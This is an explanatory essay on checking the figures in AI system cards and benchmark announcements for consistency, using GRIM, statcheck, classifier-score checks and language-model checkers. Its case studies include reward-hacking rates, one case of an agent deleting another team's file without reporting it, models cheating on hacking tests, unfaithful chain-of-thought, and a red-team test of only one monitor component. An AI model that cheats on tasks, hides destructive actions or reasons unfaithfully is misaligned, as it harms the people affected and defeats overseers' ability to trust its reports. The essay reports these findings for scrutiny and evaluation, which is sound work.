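- Averages over runs. The testers ran every request ten times and counted 34 compliances in 2,000 runs.
- Unequal runs. The testers ran most requests once but repeated borderline ones five times, then averaged the runs of each request. Model X complied every time with three requests and in two of five runs with a fourth.
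- Unstated exclusions. If Model X complied three times and 1.7% is correct, the real denominator was between 172 and 181. The testers therefore dropped 19 to 28 requests without saying so.

Rounding can also cause a false alarm. One item in 80 is exactly 1.25%, which some software rounds to 1.3% and other software to 1.2%, so a careful check accepts either value.

Anthropic's 74.5% for Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified are probably averages over more than one run. The full test has 500 problems, each worth 0.2 points, so the last digit of a single run's score is always even, and neither score is possible. OpenAI used only 477 of the problems, but 74.9% isn't possible on those either, because 357 solved problems make 74.8% and 358 make 75.1%. An average of two runs could produce either score, but a reader who thought the score came from a single run would misjudge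 its precision.

When a percentage fails the test, it is sensible to ask the authors for the count, the denominator and how they combined the scores, not to accuse them of misconduct. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) collects examples of the test's misuse from journal debates and from PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published papers.

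### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It measures capability, not safety, but it suits GRIM well because it is small and gives no partial credit. Forlini quotes scores from several versions of OpenAI's announcement in September 2026, including 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 80.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If there were fewer than 100 problems, a reader can tell from the scores of 97.6%, 87.8% and 80.5% that there were either 41 or 82. Only 41, 42 and 82 to 85 problems can produce 97.6%. Of these, only 41 and 82 can also produce 87.8%, and both fit 80.5%. If there were 41 problems, the models solved 40, 36 and 33. The match is unlikely to be luck, since three random percentages would have at most about a one in 40 chance of all fitting the same denominator below 100.

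The benchmark's documentation confirms the smaller number, 41. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of them public, and reports results on the private ones unless it states otherwise. OpenAI's figure for Astra can't include the public problems, because 42 out of 43 would round to 97.7%. An average of two runs on the 41 private problems, with a denominator of 82, would also fit.

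Each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little here. Astra's score of 40 out of 41 has an exact 95% confidence interval of 87.1% to 99.9%.

Forlini also gives a score of 83% for Sol, which shows why the number of decimals matters. Solving 34 of 41 problems gives 82.9%, so a score of 83% is possible if it was rounded to a whole number, but a score of 83.0% is not. Anyone checking a score needs the figure as the developer printed it, because a journalist may have rounded it.

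#### The corrections to FrontierMath

On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released the second version of the benchmark, which it described as addressing errors in 42% of the problems. Its list of changes gives enough figures to check that percentage:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Left in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Implied size of version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
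| Corrected or removed | 42.7% | 38.0% | 42.0% |

The 42% is right if it means the 147 problems corrected or removed, as a share of the original 350. Counting only the corrected problems would give 39%, and dividing the 147 by the 338 problems that remain would give 43%. The calculation assumes that Epoch AI added no new problems, which is likely given the round totals of 300 and 50.

The audit also shows a serious limit of arithmetic checks. GRIM can confirm that a model solved 40 of 41 problems according to the answer key, but not that the key is right. Every score on the first version could have passed, even though about two in five problems had some kind of error. Finding those errors required people or models that could do the mathematics.

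### Cheating rates over 25 scenarios

A safety example is harder to resolve. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, which here means an agent cheating to complete an ordinary task. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a file another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

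Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table checks five of the rates against two possible totals, assuming every scenario had the same number of runs. Some of the rates come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Cheating rate | Count out of 125 (5 runs per scenario) | Count out of 725 (29 runs per scenario) |
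|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Impossible | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 10 | 58 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Impossible | 369 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Impossible | 455 |

Faisal describes these as percentages of scenarios, which can't be right. One scenario out of 25 is 4%, so a model can't cheat in 0.8% of them. Gray Swan's definition counts runs, so the error is in Faisal's description. GRIM is good at catching this kind of mistake.

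A rate of 4.1% requires at least 27 runs per scenario, and getting all five rates requires at least 29. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but not how many variants each scenario had. With one variant per scenario, there would be only 125 runs, and three of the five rates would be impossible. So some scenarios must have had several variants, unless Gray Swan excluded runs or gave partial credit.

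If every scenario has the same number of variants, the number of runs per scenario must be a multiple of five:

- Thirty runs would fit the five rates above, but not the 18.6% that Gray Swan gives for another model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen.
- Thirty-five would not fit 62.8%.
- Forty fits everything, but only because 25 × 40 is 1,000, at which point every percentage with one decimal is possible.

The published rates are therefore consistent with eight variants per scenario, but also with many unequal arrangements. For example, if some scenarios have three variants and others four, their rates have different denominators, and the average can take far more values. The rates show no sign of an error, but GRIM can't determine how many runs there were. Faisal notes that Gray Swan publishes its data by model and environment, which is a better place to look for that number.

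The test also can't show how much independent evidence the runs provide. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1% of runs. With 1,000 independent runs, the interval would be about 3.0% to 5.5%. The reported interval is probably wider because Gray Swan allowed for clustering within scenarios.

The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar study easier to check by giving counts. In July 2026 it reported how often models tried to cheat on hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking a system outside the task. The Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives 67 attempts in 475 runs for GPT-5.4 (14.1%), 60 for GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) and 54 for GPT-5.5 (11.4%). All three percentages match their counts if each model had 475 runs. The article gives that total only for GPT-5.4, but it is the only total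 that fits both of the other results. The article gives only percentages for Claude Opus 4.7 (9.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview (7.8%). If those models also had 475 runs, they tried to cheat 43 and 37 times.

### Standard deviations and reconstructed samples

GRIMMER, which scrutiny's *GRIMMER* credits to Anaya (2016) and Allard (2018), extends the check to the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If the scores are whole numbers, their squares also add up to a whole number. For *N* scores with average *M* and standard deviation SD, that sum is:

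Σ*x*² = (*N* − 1) × SD² + *N* × *M*²

Suppose a grader marks ten answers in whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the report gives an average of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 1.00. The squares of the marks would have to add up to 9 × 1.00² + 10 × 3.2², or 111.4. Because the standard deviation is rounded, the sum could be anything from about 111.3 to 111.5. The squares of whole numbers always add up to a whole number, and this range contains none, so the reported figures are impossible.

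A related method, SPRITE, searches for sets of scores that would produce the reported average and standard deviation. It starts with a set that has the right average, then repeatedly raises one score and lowers another by the same amount until the standard deviation matches. Any sets it finds show what the data might have looked like, and if it finds none, the reported figures may be wrong.

Neither method adds much for a plain success rate, because the percentage already determines the spread of the ones and zeros. Both methods need the average, the standard deviation and the number of scores, and the scores must be whole numbers. An uplift study might report these if experts mark each participant's plan out of ten. Suppose 12 novices average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 3.9. Only one set of marks fits: nine zeros, one 4 and two 10s. Two of the novices therefore produced plans that earned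 full marks, which a reader could not tell from the low average alone.

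## Checking reported numbers against each other, by formula and by language model

GRIM checks one percentage against one denominator. But reports usually include several numbers that depend on each other, such as two rates and their difference, so a reader can recompute one from the rest. This catches some errors that GRIM misses, because a figure can be possible on its own and still be inconsistent with the others.

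### Recomputing p-values

A t-test, the standard way to compare two averages, produces a test statistic, which measures the difference relative to the noise in the data. It also has degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of observations. Together these determine the p-value, but psychologists usually print all three, as in "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used this redundancy to check 258,105 results with a program called statcheck. It works in four steps:

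1. Convert the article to plain text.
2. Find the results written exactly in the style of the American Psychological Association (APA).
3. Recompute each p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom.
4. Compare it with the printed p-value. A mismatch is an inconsistency, and a gross inconsistency if it changes whether the result is significant at the 5% level.

The program statcheck allows for rounding. A t-value of exactly 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.055, which contradicts a reported "p < .05". But a printed 2.0 can stand for anything from 1.95 to 2.05, and at 2.05 the p-value is 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

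Of the 16,695 articles with results that statcheck could read, 49.6% contained at least one inconsistency and 12.9% contained at least one gross inconsistency. Of the individual results, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among other results (0.97%). Authors may check a result less carefully when it is the one they hoped for.

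Critics objected mainly to false alarms. A researcher who corrects for multiple comparisons may print a larger p-value than the test statistic implies, and statcheck flags it. Nuijten and colleagues knew this but thought it hardly mattered, because only 96 of the 30,717 articles they had downloaded contained the word "Bonferroni". Schmidt called this an important flaw in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), because it penalises people who make appropriate corrections.

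The dispute grew after one researcher posted statcheck's reports on PubPeer. Critics complained that false alarms on the site could damage reputations, according to the developers' *Statcheck response* (2016). The researcher conceded in a *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016) that the program sometimes makes mistakes, and was rescanning the articles with a newer version.

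The developers then measured its accuracy in *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). Depending on the settings, statcheck flagged 85.3% to 100% of real inconsistencies and correctly passed 96.0% to 100% of consistent results. A reader's comment under Nuijten's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018) gives the counts as 29 hits, 5 misses and 19 false alarms. The hits and misses match the 85.3% figure (29 of 34). By these counts, 19 of the 48 flags (40%) were wrong. Most printed results are correct, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong flags. The validity study also found that corrections were more common than the developers had thought, though not common enough to explain the high error rate in psychology.

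Statcheck also misses many results. In an early comparison with a hand search, it read only 67.5% of them, mostly because the others were in tables or had an extra number in the middle. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, showed that replacing a comma with a semicolon is enough to make statcheck miss a result. In one test, it read 43 of 52 made-up results as chi-square tests, though most of them were not. Böschen concludes that nobody should use statcheck to detect irregularities.

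Statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from reported test statistics, seems useful as long as someone checks what it flags. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared two journals that adopted the program with two similar journals that did not, covering more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used it. The journals chose whether to adopt it, so other changes may have contributed.

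System cards rarely use APA style, so statcheck would find little to check in them. But a reader can still check a reported p-value whenever a card prints the counts behind it. If the card for Model X gave a p-value of 2% for the comparison with Model W, instead of the correct 22%, a reader could tell from the two counts that the developer had made a mistake or used a very different test.

### A filter with four incompatible figures

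Classifiers, which sort items into two groups, offer more to check. Suppose the developer of Model X adds a filter that should block harmful requests and let harmless ones through. Three rates usually describe such a filter:

- Recall is the share of harmful requests that it blocks.
- Precision is the share of blocked requests that were harmful.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks.

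Together with the number of harmful requests in the test, *P*, these determine the whole table of hits and misses:

Harmful and blocked = recall × *P*

Harmful and let through = *P* − (harmful and blocked)

Harmless and blocked = (harmful and blocked) × (1 − precision) / precision

All harmless requests = (harmless and blocked) / false positive rate

Now suppose the card describes a test of 1,000 requests, of which 10% were harmful, and reports a recall of 90%, a precision of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Each figure is plausible and passes GRIM, but the three are inconsistent. A recall of 90% means the filter blocked 90 of the 100 harmful requests. A precision of 90% means those 90 were 90% of all blocked requests, so the filter also blocked 10 harmless ones. The test contained 900 harmless requests, so the false positive rate should be about 1.1%, not 5%.

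| | If the precision is right | If the false positive rate is right |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful, let through | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless, blocked | 10 | 45 |
| Harmless, let through | 890 | 855 |

At least one of the four figures must be wrong, though the arithmetic can't show which. Changing the false positive rate to 1.1%, the precision to 67% or the share of harmful requests to 33% would each make the figures consistent. Changing only the recall would not, because the filter would have had to block 405 harmful requests when there were only 100.

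One innocent explanation is that the developer measured precision on another set, in which a third of the requests were harmful. Precision depends heavily on this share. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, then with the same recall and a false positive rate of 5%, fewer than 2% of blocked requests would be harmful. A precision figure is therefore of little use unless the card also reports the share of harmful requests in the set.

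### An audit of machine-learning papers

Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, used this kind of reconstruction on 49 papers about software that predicts which parts of a program contain defects. Of 2,456 results, 262 (10.7%) were inconsistent, 1,479 passed, and 715 had too few figures to check. The error rate among the results they could check was therefore 15%. Of the 12 papers that needed to correct for multiple comparisons, seven did so only partially or not at all. Twenty-two of the 49 papers contained at least one error of either kind.

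The audit has small problems of its own. The text gives the number of uncheckable results as 823, but a table gives 715. Both could be right if 108 results had too few figures to reconstruct fully but failed some simpler check, such as a score outside its possible range. The paper doesn't explain the difference. At one point it also reports errors in 22 of 35 papers, but three of those 22 were among the 14 papers that reported too little for a full check, so the correct figure is 19 of 35.

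These results come from one specialised field before 2019, so they can't show how common such errors are in current system cards. The error rate may also be somewhat too high. Kovács and Fazekas (2023) warn in *mlscorecheck* that the older tool used for the audit can raise false alarms because it doesn't account for how researchers averaged their scores.

Fazekas and Kovács (2023) explain the method behind their free software package, mlscorecheck, in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. The program takes the reported scores, their rounding and a description of the test as input. For a simple test, it goes through every possible number of correctly identified positives and works out which numbers of correctly identified negatives would produce each reported score. If no pair of whole numbers fits all the scores, either the scores contradict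 each other or the description of the test is wrong.

In one example, a test has 100 positive and 1,000 negative items, and the classifier gets 81 of the positives and 850 of the negatives right. Its accuracy is 0.8464, which the program accepts as consistent with the other scores. If someone misprints the accuracy as 0.8474, no possible table of counts fits the scores.

Researchers often test a classifier on several parts of a dataset in turn, then either average the scores or pool the counts. In an example with five parts, the same answers give a precision of 76.1% by averaging and 74.6% by pooling. A reader who assumed the wrong method could accuse the researchers of an error they had not made. The package can handle averaged scores, but only for accuracy and three related measures.

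If the test is described correctly, a contradiction found this way is certain. The method has exposed a flaw shared by more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina, which biased the ranking of methods in almost all of them. In 11 papers on predicting premature birth, information from the test data had leaked into training and made the results look far too good. A team that included Kovács first found this by rebuilding the methods, but the package can detect it from the printed scores alone.

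### Rounding intervals

A reader who recomputes numbers by hand can easily raise false alarms too. The abstract of Gringras's scaffold study states that benchmark choice explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold explains 0.5%, "about 33× less". But 15.1 divided by 0.5 is 30.2, so the 33 looks like a mistake.

Checking the claim properly means replacing each printed number with its rounding interval, the range of values that would round to it. A figure of 15.1% could be anything from 15.05% to 15.15%, and 0.5% anything from 0.45% to 0.55%. The smallest possible ratio is 15.05/0.55, or 27.4, and the largest is 15.15/0.45, or 33.7. The claimed ratio of 33 lies inside this range, so it is consistent with the printed numbers. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 0.5%, because rounding can change a small number by a large fraction of its value.

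An appendix to the study settles the matter with F-statistics of 3,904 for the benchmark and 119 for the scaffold. In this analysis, the ratio of the F-statistics equals the ratio of explained variation, so the benchmark explains 32.8 times as much variation as the scaffold.

Rounding can also make a correct difference look wrong. Gringras reports scores of 94.3% and 99.2% on the bias test in two answer formats and a gap of 4.8 points, although subtracting the printed scores gives 4.9. Each format had 600 answers (60 items × five models × two setups), and the only counts that round to the printed scores are 566 and 595. The gap is therefore 29 answers, or 4.83 points, which rounds to the printed 4.8.

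The filter's figures still contradict each other after allowing for rounding. Even if the developer rounded the precision to a whole percentage, the filter must have blocked exactly 10 harmless requests, but a false positive rate that rounds to 5% requires between 41 and 49.

### Language models as checkers

Formulas work only on numbers whose relationship someone has already identified. A language model can read a whole report and notice, for example, that the text mentions 500 steps while a table lists 1,000. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports this and many other mistakes in published AI papers. In its checker, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid proofs and contradictions. A second copy removes false alarms and marks the mistakes that might affect the paper's results or mislead readers. Further steps sort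 the mistakes by type and suggest corrections.

The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. It flagged at least one in 99.2% of papers, though most were minor. The average rose from 3.8 to 5.9 at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, and from 4.1 to 5.2 at ICLR between 2018 and 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the trend, because it also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages of the NeurIPS papers. But newer papers may have more formulas and figures per page, which would give authors more chances to make mistakes.

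To measure precision, the researchers checked 316 flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They were judging their own software. They also took the flags only from papers in which it had marked at least one mistake as serious, so the rate for all papers may differ. Many false alarms came from converting PDF files to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, so the checker reported the formula as wrong.

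To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them, and 62% of those in tables and figures. If these rates held everywhere, the 4.66 flags per paper would include about 3.9 real mistakes, out of about 6.5 in an average paper. This is a rough estimate, since planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

The paper's abstract also contains a denominator error. It states that the checker can propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the identified mistakes, but the correct figure is 65.4%. The researchers looked at 240 confirmed mistakes, for which the checker proposed 207 fixes, and 157 of those were correct. The abstract's 75.8% is the share of proposed fixes that were correct.

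In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Different models seem to miss different errors, so using two or three helps more than running the same one again. Litvak ran the models between March and June 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

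The test did not measure false positives, so the 93 is less impressive than it looks. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to catch its 71 errors. The 11 entries in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 comments in all, so a team that pooled every system's output would have to read about 364 per paper. Many must be duplicates, and some of the rest probably describe real faults in the original papers, but nobody knows how many are wrong.

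*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a better way to test software that checks clinical trial reports. The software uses a language model to help match differently worded labels, but the model doesn't make the final decision about whether the numbers agree. The researchers simulate a cancer trial, keep a clean copy of its tables and listings, and plant 15 discrepancies in a second copy. Anything the software flags in the clean copy is a false alarm. A developer could test its own checker this way, using an old system card whose figures it has verified.

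### Omissions

In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For instance, Litvak had deleted one paper's statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure and exclusion. A careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had left out any results, but no system's output raised that question.

Automated checks are good at finding contradictions because a program can compare the two conflicting passages. An omission may leave nothing in the text to flag, so finding missing information calls for a checklist. Nearly all the gaps in the sentence about Model X are omissions.

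Giving the checklist to a language model may not be enough. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) found that models were good at confirming that a trial report contained an item but unreliable at noticing that one was missing, and tended to mark items as compliant by default. The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and they received only the text, without figures or tables. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), a study of 17 rheumatology articles, two models performed differently when checking whether an article reported how many participants had missing data, the item closest to reporting dropped runs in a safety evaluation.

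A person should therefore fill in the checklist and quote the sentence that answers each item. A model can then check the quotations, which models do better than searching for missing information.

### An order of checks before publication

No study has compared different orders of checks. For a system card, a sensible one would be:

1. Fill in the reporting checklist first, with added questions about dropped runs and funding if it is STREAM's, because the later checks need the counts and definitions that it asks for.
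2. Use a script to regenerate every number and chart from the stored results, and compare them with the draft. Someone should also read the labels, since Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview contained mislabelled charts.
3. Run GRIM on every percentage and check that subtotals add up. This can still reveal an error after the second step, for example if the script itself used the wrong denominator.
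4. Recompute differences, ratios, p-values and classifier scores from the other printed numbers, allowing for rounding.
5. Give the draft to at least two different language models, and ask them to quote both passages for each contradiction. A person then checks every flag against the stored results. A developer that doesn't want to send an unpublished card to a rival can run a downloadable model on its own computers.
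6. Repeat the second, third and fourth steps on the final version. Someone who corrects a table at the last minute can easily forget the same number in the summary.

The software costs very little. Bianchi and colleagues paid less than 50 cents per paper, and Litvak paid about 30 cents using GPT-5.5. Most of the expense is the time people spend checking flags. The earlier steps reduce that time by removing many errors before a language model reads the draft. If the card includes the counts, outsiders can do everything except regenerate the numbers.

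## Published figures that were changed or contradicted themselves

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, all published figures or charts that they later changed or that contradicted the surrounding text. The problems were discovered in different ways, and no single check would have caught them all. Checks before publication are also easy to skip in launch week.

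### The GPT-6 Astra announcement

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 in a blog post that compared its scores with those of older and rival models. The post went up shortly after 2 p.m. New York time, came down, and returned later that afternoon with different numbers. By the following evening, OpenAI had changed some of them again. Forlini found the changes by comparing the Internet Archive's saved copies of the post.

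| Test | Model | First version | Changed to | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI's internal version) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
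| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | No further change reported |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | No further change reported |

Some of the changes made Astra look better. Its FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 temporarily doubled from 9.8 to 19.6 percentage points. The test has 41 problems, so Fable's count of solved problems went from 36 to 32 and then to 34. Other changes made Astra look worse by comparison. OpenAI doubled the hacking score of Astra's predecessor and raised both Anthropic models' scores on HealthBench, a medical test. Developers usually copy rivals' scores from public leaderboards, so OpenAI may have changed a rival's score only because it switched to another source.

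In the first version, Sol hallucinated 2.9 times as often as Astra, a gap of 8.0 percentage points. In the second version, Sol hallucinated 4.7 times as often, but the gap shrank to 7.4 percentage points.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact model version, scaffold and run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". Neither part of this explanation fits all the changes. Chance could easily explain a fall from 4.2% to 2% only if the test had fewer than about 480 questions, assuming the two runs used separate random questions. Runs on the same questions vary less, so the limit would be lower. Readers can't check this because the system card doesn't give the number of questions, the omission that Reuel and Hardy criticised. Noise also can't easily explain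 why both rates later returned to exactly their original values. OpenAI probably had two sets of results, perhaps from different settings or graders, and switched back to the first.

The ExploitBench change fits OpenAI's note about maximum scores, but it conflicts with the second part of the explanation because customers could not buy the reasoning level that produced the 11.5% figure. OpenAI said it was considering restoring the 5.5% figure.

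A draft for journalists listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published post listed it as 99.99%. This change of about 1.4 points is much smaller than the 37-point gap between the powerful scaffold (99.9%) and the standard one (63%).

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores changed in the last hours before a launch, since the model version, scaffold and grader often change then too. Chen wanted companies to report what had changed about a test whenever they revise its score. A dated note under OpenAI's table with the old figure, the new figure and the reason would have done this. To avoid the changes, OpenAI would have had to lock the settings in advance and fill in the table directly from stored results. Forlini reports that separate research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication, which can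 lead to mix-ups.

### Two charts in the Mythos Preview card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, contradicts itself on the results of a test with false premises, such as a theory that does not exist. The testers asked about each premise twice, once directly ("Does X exist?") and once as if it were real. They counted a model as dishonest if it rejected the premise the first time but accepted it the second. The chart's caption reads "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview has the tallest bar, at 80.0%, but the text describes it as the most consistent model and the most likely to push back.

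A figure on input hallucinations two pages later has the same problem. In an input hallucination, a model pretends, for example, to have run a tool it was never given or to have read a missing attachment. The caption reads "Hallucination rate", and Mythos Preview again has the tallest bars, but the text gives it the lowest rate on both parts of the test.

The captions are almost certainly wrong and the text right. Anthropic says it chose the prompts for the second figure because Claude Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate on them, so Opus 4.6 should have an unusually high hallucination rate. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a page in a machine-made wiki about the card, gives the bars for missing tools as 26.0% for Opus 4.6 and 84.8% for Mythos Preview. These values make sense only if they show the share of prompts on which a model did *not* hallucinate. On that reading, Mythos Preview would have hallucinated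 on 76 of the 500 prompts and Opus 4.6 on 370, though the choice of prompts exaggerates that gap.

A reader of the card noticed both charts, then uploaded the file to Opus 4.6 and asked it to identify any problems with the charts. The model flagged the same two.

Anthropic published a corrected version of the card on 8 April. Its changelog lists two misspelt model names, a quotation that came from Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview, a confusing name for an internal index, and findings from an outside group, Eleos AI Research, that did not match the group's latest report. The changelog does not mention the charts, and that version leaves both captions unchanged. Another wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, dates a second round of corrections to 14 April but does not list them, so it is unclear whether Anthropic fixed the captions.

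GRIM and similar tests would not have helped, because 80.0% is a possible score for either honesty or dishonesty. A note saying whether higher or lower scores are better probably would have, because anyone adding it to a chart of "dishonesty" would have had to check which model scored highest. The same card has "Higher is better" under a chart of how well models follow Anthropic's constitution, and a similar note about lower numbers under a chart of refusals.

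### Corrections in three changelogs

Anthropic has listed corrections at the front of its system cards since at least October 2025, when the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) corrected the first author named in a footnote. The table groups the corrections in three 2026 cards by type.

| Card | Typing and naming errors | Wrong scores | Wrong test conditions | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
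| Opus 4.6 (changes from 6 February to 6 March) | "OSWorld" for "OSWorld-Verified"; "model card" for "system card"; capitals in footnotes | MMMU-Pro, 70.7% to 70.6%; Humanity's Last Exam with tools, 53.1% to 53.0%; BrowseComp, 83.97% to 83.73% with one agent and 86.81% to 86.57% with several | None | Links to a later risk report; a reworded commitment |
| Opus 4.8 (3 June) | None | None | "A 1M token limit" should have been "an unlimited token budget" | None |
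| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (11 June) | Spelling and formatting | None | "Mythos" for "Fable" on figures in three sections; wrong effort level for the best result on Vending-Bench | A misdescribed figure; a missing credit; a new description of safeguards that had themselves changed |

All four corrected scores fell by no more than a quarter of a percentage point. Three fell because Anthropic had improved the software that detects cheating, such as finding a leaked answer online. The changelog explains the BrowseComp corrections in enough detail for readers to check them. For the single agent, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers as wrong without rerunning the questions. For the team of agents, it flagged 11 answers, blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and eight answers were still correct. Both setups therefore lost three correct answers and 0.24 percentage points, which is consistent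 with a test of 1,200 to 1,300 questions. The correction was stricter for the single agent, which might also have solved some of its three questions on a second try.

Errors in the reported test conditions matter more than these small changes in score. One chart in the original card gave the wrong model name. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so readers would have thought that some results came from the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic also corrected the setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from maximum to high effort. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic fixed a mistake that made one test seem to have a spending limit when it had none.

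A companion document, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, contains a more serious correction. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that its red-teamers had attacked only one key component of the system that monitors the model. The correction changed no numbers, but it weakened the evidence for that system's safety.

None of the four corrected scores comes from a safety test. The safety scores may have contained no errors, but errors in them are also less likely to be found, because outsiders can't compare results from private tests with other people's, as they can with public benchmarks.

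A system card's changelog resembles a journal's erratum, a dated notice correcting a published paper. In a good erratum, the journal also explains whether the paper's conclusions still hold, which these changelogs mostly omit. Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 card within two days and the Opus 4.8 card within six, much faster than most journals correct papers. The medical journals in the COMPare project did not publish most of the letters of correction.

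A changelog contains only errors that the publisher found and decided to list. Anthropic has the original version of the Opus 4.6 card at a separate web address, so readers can compare the two versions and look for unlisted changes. After a silent edit, as in OpenAI's announcement, readers can do this only if somebody saved a copy. The contrast is a little unfair to OpenAI, because its announcement was a launch post, which is partly advertising, and companies write system cards more formally.

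Changes of wording belong in a changelog too. The first Opus 4.6 card stated that Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. The corrected card narrows this to "all future frontier models", which Anthropic explained was the wording of the original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. Without a changelog entry, the edit could have looked like an attempt to back out of the promise.

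### A disputed claim without a number

Some statements in system cards are hard to correct because they contain no figure. One such statement is about a test of whether a model's written reasoning reveals how it reached its answer. Testers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A but its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning is unfaithful.

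Anthropic wrote in the Claude Opus 4 card that the model used such hints much less than earlier models, and "in some settings essentially not at all". In later cards it wrote that it had no workable test of this kind, because recent models rarely misbehaved in the way the test required. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 rerun that used research software from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that every Claude model it tested still followed hints. Sonnet 4.5 followed one type of misleading hint, a black square next to the suggested option, on 24% of the eligible questions.

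Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, had pointed out the mistake, and the rerun's author expected the company to correct the cards. The cautious sentence about Opus 4 may still be true, since misleading hints in which the user suggested an answer had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5. The broader claim in the later cards is harder to defend. However, the rerun did not reproduce earlier published results for another model, DeepSeek R1, and its author was only about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

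Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by reporting the number of questions for each type of hint and how often the model followed the hint. Readers would then have seen whether enough cases remained to make the test useful.

### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. The length is how long the task takes a person. METR has about 230 tasks that take between one second and more than 20 hours, and each model usually attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

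P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

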